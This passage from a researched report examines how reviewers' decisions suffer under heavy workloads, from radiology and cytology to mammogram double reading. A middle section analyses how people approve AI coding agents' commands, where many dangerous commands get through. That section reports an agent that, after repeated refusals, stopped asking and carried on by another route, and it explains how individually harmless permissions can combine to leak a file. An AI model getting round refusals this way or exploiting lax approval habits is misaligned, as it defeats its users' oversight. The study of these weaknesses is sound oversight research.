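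Each additional patient already in a doctor's care raised the odds by 18% that the next one would be an easier case. About 18% of all patients were easier cases. If a doctor with an ordinary load picked easier cases at that rate, having three more patients in care would raise the share to about 27%.

Easier patients spent less time in the doctor's care, a difference of about 46% for a doctor with the average load of 4.3 patients. KC and colleagues describe this as a short-term gain in productivity, but much of it arises because people who are less ill need less treatment, so a doctor who finishes more cases has not necessarily done more work.

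An example shows how misleading the count can be. Each day, a reviewer with 360 minutes to work receives 40 easy items that take 3 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 15 minutes each, for a total of 420 minutes of work. The table compares two ways of working through the same queue for 20 days, starting with no backlog.

| | In order of arrival | Easy items first |
|---|---|---|
| Items decided per day | 51 | 56 |
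| Items waiting after 20 days | 171 | 80 |
| Hard items among those waiting | 57 | 80 |
| Work waiting | 1,200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Wait for a new easy item | 3.3 days | less than a day |
| Wait for a new hard item | 3.3 days | 5 days |

A reviewer who takes easy items first appears to be 9% more productive than one who doesn't, and to have less than half the backlog, but both have the same amount of work left. The items left in the easy-first reviewer's backlog are hard, and a reviewer can decide only 24 of them in a day. A manager used to 56 a day would think the team had slowed down.

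The hard items are also getting older, and their wait grows by a quarter of a day each day. If reviewers then rush them to meet a deadline, as some patent examiners may have done with difficult applications, they will spend the least time on the items that need it most.

### Does picking easy cases make people slower?

KC and colleagues also looked for long-term drawbacks by ranking the doctors by how strongly each one turned to easier patients when busy. The half who did so most took longer per patient overall and brought in less revenue. Bradley Staats, one of the researchers, told Government Executive (2017) that doctors who keep choosing simple cases miss the chance to learn from difficult ones.

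This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that busy doctors choose easier patients. The study compares different doctors, and those who are already slow may pick easy patients because they find it harder to keep up. The "long-term" figures are averages over the same two years, so they don't show that anyone became slower after a period of avoiding hard cases. A better test would follow doctors before and after the hospital changed how it assigned patients. The harm to patients is also uncertain, because the study measured time and revenue, not what happened to the sicker people who waited.

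### The time it takes to choose

Choosing an item takes time as well. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) studied 2.4 million readings by radiologists at a company that reads scans for hospitals. The company assigned scans to radiologists at random and told them to read in order of arrival, but they could open any scan in their queue. The radiologists read out of order about 42% of the time, according to Local Job Network, although the average queue held only 5.6 scans.

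The radiologists tended to pick scans that they expected to finish quickly or that resembled the one they had just read. Both habits slowed them down, especially picking the quickest scans. Health Imaging's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* reports that reading time rose by 13%. Keeping to the assigned order would have saved the company 2,494 hours a year and raised its profit by 3%.

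KC and colleagues suggest that the lost time was spent searching the list. That would explain why a doctor could feel efficient while losing time, since each quick scan is finished sooner but finding it takes extra time. Ibanez and colleagues report in their online appendix that radiologists with longer queues reordered more but also read faster. A simple comparison of busy and quiet periods could therefore make reordering look helpful, when people were actually hurrying because the queue was longer.

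Item counts can hide a loss of capacity as well as a shift towards easy work. In the worked example, suppose that choosing items makes each one take 13% longer. The reviewer who takes easy items first now decides 53 a day and has 135 waiting after 20 days. Both figures still look better than the 51 and 171 of the reviewer who works in order of arrival, but the work waiting has grown to about 2,000 minutes, compared with 1,200.

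Shared lists can also cause delays, because an item waits until someone picks it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that researchers at West Virginia University studied a system in which radiologists working from home choose scans from a common pool, and concluded that such systems contribute to delays in hospitals. While a patient waits for a result, the hospital can't give their bed to someone else.

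### When reviewers should choose their own order

Reviewers have a good reason to do short items first. In the table, new items wait an average of about 1.7 days when easy items go first and 3.3 days when items are handled in order of arrival. If every item matters equally, halving the average wait justifies a longer delay for a third of them. This reasoning fails if the hard items are also the urgent ones, as they often are in an emergency department, where the easy patients are by definition less seriously ill.

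Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks. A radiologist who sees a note about a possible stroke should read that scan before its turn. Ibanez and colleagues found that experienced doctors departed from the order more often and lost less time by doing so, which suggests that people get better at choosing. Reordering still slowed doctors down on average. The study measured speed, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether some of those departures helped patients.

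Grouping similar items is the most promising way to reorder a queue. A reviewer who reads ten knee X-rays in a row doesn't have to keep recalling what to look for in a new part of the body. Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists read faster when similar scans happened to arrive together. Radiologists lost this benefit when they grouped the scans themselves, because arranging them took more time than the repetition saved. Software could keep the benefit by grouping similar items before they reached the reviewer, provided it still moved urgent items to the front.

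## People approving the actions of AI agents

People who supervise AI coding agents get items to review while they are busy with something else, whereas a radiologist can finish one scan before opening the next. The agent stops partway through a task to ask permission for an action, and its user can approve it, refuse it or tell the program to stop asking. Later, someone may review the finished code in a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared codebase.

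Approving a prompt takes one keystroke, while refusing takes longer because the user then has to work out what the agent should do instead. Over a whole day, the option that takes the least effort is to switch the prompts off, which no patent examiner or judge can do.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August 2026 study, mentioned earlier, is the largest test of how well people screen these prompts. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the firm was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that blocks risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

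Anthropic's figures imply this overlap:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands it let through were probably harder to recognise. Requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

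Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the study measures false approvals but not sensitivity.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This doesn't prove that anyone became less careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Suppose half of the testers are careful and have a 30% chance of catching a dangerous command at any point in the session, while the other half are quick and have a 4% chance. The early rate would be 17%. If nearly everyone who gets past 50 prompts is quick, the late rate would be about 5% even if nobody's attention changed.

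### How people treat real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier 2026 account. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%. Users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so most refusals would have some other reason, such as a command that doesn't fit the task.

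The 39% figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no. But the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much less carefully they read commands. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in plain language before the work begins, and people may also reject a plan to change a detail.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. About 62% had at some point bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. New users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and experienced users more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

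Switching prompts off can be reasonable if the agent runs in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Still, the 97% covers only the prompts that people left on, so it understates how readily users as a whole allow commands.

Surveys suggest that people who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its commands carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

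In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. If those who said they read carefully resemble Anthropic's testers, many of them overestimate how much they notice.

### Would people take more care with their own code?

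The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Experiments on AI advice only partly support this objection. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to accept wrong AI advice more often. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made those who received AI advice more accurate, but the advice still made them much less willing to admit that they didn't know.

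Developers with more reason for caution don't report being more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the 65 people who worked on safety-critical systems said they approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than others did. Among people who had heard of security incidents involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

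*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. The reports show that people don't always check an agent's actions, even when their own files are at stake. They can't show how often people fail to check, because nobody reports a command that they stopped in time.

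Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

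Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product. It published the study to support making the automated check the default, which lets its agents work longer without stopping. Anthropic also chose what to compare, though that doesn't make the count of 143 wrong. A classifier may be better at catching "clearly dangerous" commands than the mistakes agents usually make. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

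Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted in an August 2026 blog post that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't keep them safe. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent verification of Anthropic's safety claims.

### Habit, rarity and lack of time

People could miss a dangerous command because they are used to clicking "approve", because dangerous commands are rare, or because they are in a hurry.

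Habit formed during the session explains little of Anthropic's result. If every tester had caught commands at the early rate of 17%, the overall rate would have been only about 3 percentage points higher. But the testers may have formed the habit before the session. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

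Rarity could explain much more. A tester who saw one dangerous command among 50 prompts faced a prevalence of 2%. In Wauters's browser game, about a third of the commands were threats, and players missed roughly a third of those threats. Going from catching two thirds of bad items to 13.6% is a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues found a shift of about 1.8 in image searches when targets became rare, so an effect of that size would be enough to explain the drop. But Wauters's players also knew they were looking for threats, unlike Anthropic's testers.

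In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and completed 94.1% of the required ones. They most often missed a phone call to an airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of them approved. Excluding that fairly harmless call, they blocked 68% of the rest.

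Yan's results also cast doubt on whether fewer prompts would be enough to make people pay attention. In a second group, software approved eight required actions and asked people about the remaining ten actions. Bad actions made up 70% of these prompts instead of 39%, and people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no more than the first group. Some people may have judged these actions useful even though nobody had asked for them. If so, they didn't approve them because bad actions were rare or because they weren't paying attention.

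A shortage of time probably matters less here than in most queues. At 8 seconds per prompt, 100 prompts a day take about 13 minutes. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours per working day, according to a 2026 Anthropic report. Technical commands may take longer to read than Yan's plain descriptions, but the interruption is probably the larger burden. One person told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

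Deadlines can make people stop reading. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything". In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or read only part of it because of time, tiredness or too much information.

More time helps reviewers only if the prompt contains the evidence they need to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. A user who studies that line for a minute learns little more than one who glances at it. The lack of evidence in prompts can't explain why Anthropic's testers missed a command that was clearly dangerous, but it could explain many misses in real work.

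An experiment could separate these causes by giving everyone sessions of the same length and randomly varying when a dangerous command appears, how common such commands are and whether there is a deadline. It would need only about 105 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 17% versus 5%.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Pull requests show more clearly what happens when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

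The table applies the shares that He and colleagues report to every 100 pull requests at the start.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

For every 39 reviews with comments before, there were now 65, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers. Adjusted for that, the increase was from 39 to 43. Each reviewer was commenting on about as many pull requests as before, and nearly all of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review. Automated reviews covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

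Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The company's engineers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is weak evidence that lighter review did no harm, because these measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Approval without comment also doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read the code and find nothing to say.

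AI-written code took longer to review in a study by He and colleagues, which compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. Pull requests with the company's AI label took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They drew 9% more human comments, but they went through no more rounds of revision and were merged equally often.

Results elsewhere vary. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. But Salerno and colleagues cite a study that found faster merges and fewer comments when AI had helped write the code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were 21.5% less likely to be merged at any given time than those Copilot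 had not reviewed. At the company, an employee was responsible for each AI-written change and may have fixed or dropped the bad ones first, which could explain why merge rates there were equal.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests to open-source projects on GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review. A person took part in reviewing only 16%. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure therefore mostly reflects projects where people record few reviews. The kind of involvement did differ in the projects with both kinds of pull request, where about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent.

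Heavy volume may also reduce the attention that human-written code gets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. Some of the others probably contained unlabelled AI-written code. Comments per line can also fall because changes get longer.

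### AI advice under time pressure

Approving an agent's action means judging a proposal the AI has already made. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects this kind of judgement. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

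| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Expert with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Hurried experts with AI were more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it. Experts with AI also moved further towards its estimate when hurried, scoring 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown, and in the same number without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes worse, but with 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

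More time may do little good if people see the AI's answer first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision based on a set of documents. People who had an AI chatbot from the start did better than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse when they had 30. The extra time greatly improved the work of people who began alone but hardly helped the others.

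Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) says there is robust evidence that it increases reliance, but in an experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people were more likely to adopt an AI's recommendation when they had more time. They had already made their own decision, and changing one's mind takes time. A user who sees an agent's command usually hasn't already made a decision, so Rosbach's and Zhi's results seem more relevant.

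### What should carry over from other queues

People approving agents' actions should miss more dangerous commands because such commands are rare, just as medical and security screeners miss more targets when targets are rare. They should also drift towards the decision that takes the least effort, although this drift may be weaker when users risk their own files than when insurers make mistakes that affect patients. False approvals are likely to stay hidden, as they do in patent offices. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept a log of agents' actions or audited them.

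Research on decision fatigue gives little reason to think tiredness caused the fall from 17% to 5%. That fall is about 0.7 standard deviations, whereas the Swedish nurses' urgency ratings shifted by at most 0.1 after six and a half hours of calls. Habit, or a difference between quick and careful testers, is a more likely explanation, though noticing a threat may tire people more than rating a call does.

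Estimates from dedicated reviewers may be too optimistic for people whose own work is interrupted by approval prompts. However, these users know what they asked the agent to do, while an outside reviewer would have to work it out. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of participants said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky command. Users may therefore be better at noticing that an agent has strayed from the task than at recognising a dangerous command that seems to fit it.

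A refusal is also less final than in other queues. One person told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a user might let an agent read a confidential file and later let it send a report to an outside address. Each request could look harmless, but together they could leak the file.

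## Protecting decision quality when volume exceeds capacity

Fewer items need a person's judgement when a developer approves an AI agent's plan once or lets an automated check screen its commands. Organisations can also give reviewers more time per item, focus them on the riskiest items, add a second reader, check the reviewers' work or change how much effort each decision takes. Researchers have tested only a few of these remedies in large randomised trials, and two of the largest trials found no effect.

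### Letting in fewer items

curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. AI made such reports easy to write, and its developers had to read many worthless ones. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first added a form on which people had to declare any use of AI. That worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well, because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

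Ending the payments discourages people who send valuable reports as well as those who send rubbish. mjtsai's blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* relays that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Judging the change requires knowing how many genuine flaws people report now, as well as how much shorter the queue is.

A refundable deposit would separate the two groups better. Suppose a report takes almost no effort to write and earns $500 if it is genuine. Someone whose report has a 1% chance of being genuine expects to gain $5 and may as well send it. If every report required a $50 deposit, returned only for genuine ones, the same person would expect to lose $44.50, while someone with a 50% chance would still expect to gain $225. But the project would have to handle payments and refund disputes, and some people with good reports can't spare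 $50.

A limit on the number of submissions per person has the same weakness as curl's bans unless the organisation can verify who is submitting. Patent offices and insurers can, because their applicants must identify themselves. Fees suit patent applicants better than people claiming disability benefits, who are often too poor to pay and may have a legal right to a decision. These measures can also make a queue look more accurate than it is. If a fee stops someone with a good claim from applying, the effect on them is the same as a false rejection, but it won't show up in audits or appeals.

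### More time, and the limit on cervical slides

The most direct remedy is to give reviewers more time per item. Extra hours for examining secondary drug patents would probably save more money than they cost. A hard cap enforces this remedy by making it illegal for a reviewer to work faster than a set rate. The best-known cap applies to laboratory staff who check cervical smears for abnormal cells.

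In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on laboratories that rushed cytology screening. Some had quotas of over 200 slides a day or paid staff by the case (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Under a federal law passed in 1988, a person may screen no more than 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, or 50 in four hours. Ann Moriarty, who chaired a committee of pathologists on cytology screening, told Paxton that the original numbers were "just decided upon without any scientific backing". Moriarty also considered the cap a key reason that quality had improved since 1988, but laboratories had to start rechecking old slides at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the cap contributed.

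Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) later tested higher speeds in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, following three screeners in Indianapolis for eight weeks. The screeners used a system that picks out 22 spots on each slide, and they examined the whole slide only if a spot looked abnormal. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, and about 15% faster still for the last two. Colleagues rechecked every slide.

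| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses per 100 abnormal findings | 3.8 | 7.0 |

The screeners seem to have raised their threshold for calling a slide abnormal. Among the slides they marked as mildly abnormal, the share that tested positive for the virus that causes cervical cancer rose from 48% to 59%, as one would expect if they were reporting only the more convincing ones. They said in interviews that they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. The researchers had told them there was no quota, but the screeners set themselves one, and two of them used a timer.

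The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because only three people took part and the rise in misses, from 11 slides to 21, could be due to chance. The published counts are also inconsistent. The three screeners' individual figures add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 at the fastest pace (8.6%), but the combined table lists 300 (9.7%). However, a second study of the same design, with three other screeners and a different imaging system, found a larger drop in the share of slides called abnormal, from 15.5% to 10.5% as the workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day (Elsheikh 2012, *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening*, a presentation to federal advisers).

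The legal cap would not have prevented the fastest pace in Indianapolis. Since 2010, a slide has counted as half if the screener looks only at the selected spots, and as one and a half if the screener then examines all of it. Counted this way, the usual pace comes to about 66 slides a day and the fastest to about 83. At the fastest pace, the screeners worked 6.7 hours a day, and the limit for those hours is about 84 slides. A task force led by Elsheikh recommended averaging no more than 70 slides a day. A laboratory that went from 100 to 70 would need 43% more screeners for the same number of slides.

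Regulators set the limits for imaging systems based on short sessions. The highest average in one manufacturer's trial, 230 slides a day, came from a screener who worked only 4.2 hours a day. The approved maximum of 200 lightly checked slides a day leaves 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of those seconds, which leaves about 2.4 seconds for each of the 22 spots.

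Caps can also turn into targets. Under the federal rule, which Roberson (2012) quotes, laboratories must not use the maximum of 100 as a performance target and must set each person's limit based on their accuracy. Yet Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimated that 95 to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their personal limit. Bredt told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch someone going too fast. He found the breaches himself with a calculator, because the laboratories' forms showed the daily total but not whether it was too high for the hours worked.

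New York caps screeners at 80 cervical slides a day, and in August 2026 it proposed raising the cap to the federal limit of 100. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would also abolish the rule that lets directors allow especially accurate screeners to do up to 96. The change could be a useful natural experiment because New York laboratories already recheck 10% of the slides that screeners call negative. Researchers could compare misses before and after the change, and between laboratories that speed up and those that don't.

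A cap counted in slides also becomes outdated as tools change. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025), reviewing a slide took 70 seconds with a new digital system and 138 with an older one, with similar agreement with the final diagnosis. If that holds in routine work, reviewers using the new system would reach the same cap in about half the time.

### Triage: an example with 1,000 items

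Triage helps only if the sorting is accurate. Suppose 1,000 items arrive, 20 of them bad, and reviewers have 300 minutes. If a reviewer spends *t* minutes on a bad item, the chance of catching it is 1 − exp(−*t*/2). Software flags 100 items as risky. Reviewers can spend 18 seconds on every item, which gives them a 14% chance of catching each bad one. Or they can spend three minutes on each flagged item, which gives them a 78% chance of catching each bad item that was flagged, but they will miss any that weren't.

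| Use of the 300 minutes | Bad items caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds on every item | 2.8 |
| 3 minutes on each flagged item, if the flags hold 15 bad ones | 11.7 |
| 3 minutes on each flagged item, if the flags hold 4 bad ones | 3.1 |
| 3 minutes on each flagged item, if the flags are random (2 bad ones) | 1.6 |

When reviewers spend all their time on a flagged tenth of the queue, good flags quadruple the number of bad items caught, but random flags nearly halve it. The first seconds on an item help the most, so spending ten times as long on a bad item raises the chance of catching it only 5.6 times, from 0.139 to 0.777. Triage therefore catches more than reviewing the whole queue only if the flagged tenth contains more than 0.139/0.777, or about 18%, of the bad items. A random tenth would contain 10%, so the software has to be nearly twice as good as chance.

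The 18% figure depends on the assumed curve. If a reviewer needs a minute to open a file and find the relevant page, they will catch nothing in 18 seconds per item, so following any flags is better than dividing time equally. If most bad items are obvious at a glance, the flags need to be much better to improve on equal time.

Reviewers who see only flagged items also can't tell how many bad items triage missed. The reviewers in the second row would catch about 12 bad items a day whether the flagged items included 15 of the 20 bad items in the queue or 15 of 60. They could find out which by auditing some unflagged items at random. If they spend 30 of their 300 minutes on ten such items, they have 2.7 minutes for each flagged item, and their daily catch falls from 11.7 to 11.1.

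After 100 days, the reviewers will have audited 1,000 unflagged items and found about four bad ones. Suppose the flags then get worse and catch only 3 of the 20 bad items. The reviewers will notice that they are finding fewer, but that could also mean that fewer are arriving. Over the next 100 days, the audit will find about 15, which shows that the flags are missing more. This is especially important where people have a reason to evade the software, as spammers do. An organisation that retrains its software on reviewers' decisions also needs the audit, because otherwise the training data will leave out the bad items that the software missed.

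Sorting also changes prevalence. In the example, 15% of flagged items are bad but only 0.6% of the others are. If the low-prevalence effect applies, reviewers will be more alert to the flagged items than the formula assumes, and auditors will miss more of the bad items among the rest.

### A second reader

Two people can each read every item. In European breast screening, two readers usually examine each mammogram, while one is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

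In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what the second reader added in 99,013 Dutch mammograms from 2013 to 2015. Neither reader knew the other's opinion, and doctors called a woman back for tests if either reader was suspicious. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, which raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The second reader also added 530 false alarms. Each additional cancer therefore required about 1,200 more readings and came with about 6.5 more false alarms.

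The second reading was cheap. A screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and the radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of that. If the two readers cost the same, the second cost at most about €4,000 per additional cancer detected, not counting the tests on women who turned out to be healthy. For patents or asylum cases, where the reviewer's time is most of the expense, a full second review would nearly double the cost.

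Two readers also tend to overlook the same things. The first reader found 71% of the 866 cancers, including those that appeared in the two years after screening, and missed 250. If the second reader had been equally skilled and the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, the second would have found about 71% of those 250, but found only 33%. Part of the gap arises because some of the later cancers were not yet visible, but the rest means that a second reader adds less than one would expect from their skill.

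A second reader adds even less after seeing the first reader's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that second readers who can't see the first decision detect more cancers and call back more women. Having a third person settle disagreements then removes many false alarms while missing few cancers. Expecting a second reader could also make the first less careful. Coolen and colleagues could not rule this out because their readers always knew a colleague would check the same images.

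#### Reversing the order

Double reading might work better if the two readers got tired at different times. In Britain, both readers go through mammograms in batches of about 40, normally in the same order. If their attention fades, both will be least alert when reading the same women's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested having one reader start from the end of the batch, which costs nothing.

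The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres between 2012 and 2014. For each of 37,688 batches, a computer randomly chose whether the readers would use the same order or different orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same, and they disagreed equally often. The researchers had hoped to find one more cancer per 2,000 women. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was one more per 2,500, so the trial was large enough to rule out the gain they had hoped for.

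The likely reason is that there was little decline in performance to correct. NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn’t decline over time* reports that readers called back fewer women as a batch went on, without finding fewer cancers. But half of the batches contained 35 women or fewer, so the result may not apply to someone who works through hundreds of items without stopping. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, which may have weakened any benefit.

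#### AI that decides who needs two readers

The Swedish MASAI trial combined triage with double reading. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Kohli (2026) reports in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that, in early results, the AI group had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

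Detecting more cancers is useful only if they are cancers that would have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final figures for almost 106,000 women:

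| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Kohli presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but it could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so.

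The higher share of cancers caught also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the roughly 80 additional cancers might have surfaced after more than two years, and finding those early may still help. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would do harm.

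The MASAI mammography trial is the best evidence that triage can save a great deal of reviewers' time without making decisions noticeably worse. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, because the AI also helped radiologists find cancers. The trial cut reading work by 44% compared with double reading, which still left about 1.1 readings per mammogram. American clinics mostly use one reader, so they would need slightly more radiologist time to copy the scheme.

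### Checking the reviewers

An organisation can also try to improve decisions by testing reviewers or correcting their work. Baggage screeners are a natural group to test, because real weapons are so rare that it is hard to tell from their ordinary work who would notice one. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* describes a study that added simulated threats to screeners' X-ray images. The study compared people who screened for the usual 20 minutes with others who could screen for up to an hour and choose when to take a break.

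Planted threats can also improve detection by raising prevalence, but they take time to review and would probably cause more false alarms. To raise prevalence from 2% to 10% in a queue of 1,000 items, a manager would have to plant 89 bad items, which would cut the time for each item by about 8%. A planted item must also do no harm if the reviewer approves it. This is easy to ensure for a picture of a gun on a screen but much harder for an asylum case, because a judge would have to hold a hearing for a fictitious applicant.

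#### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The most rigorous test of quality checks comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' appeals, mostly about disability benefits. Each judge must decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case has thousands of pages, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the researchers who studied the Board. That leaves about an hour and a half per case.

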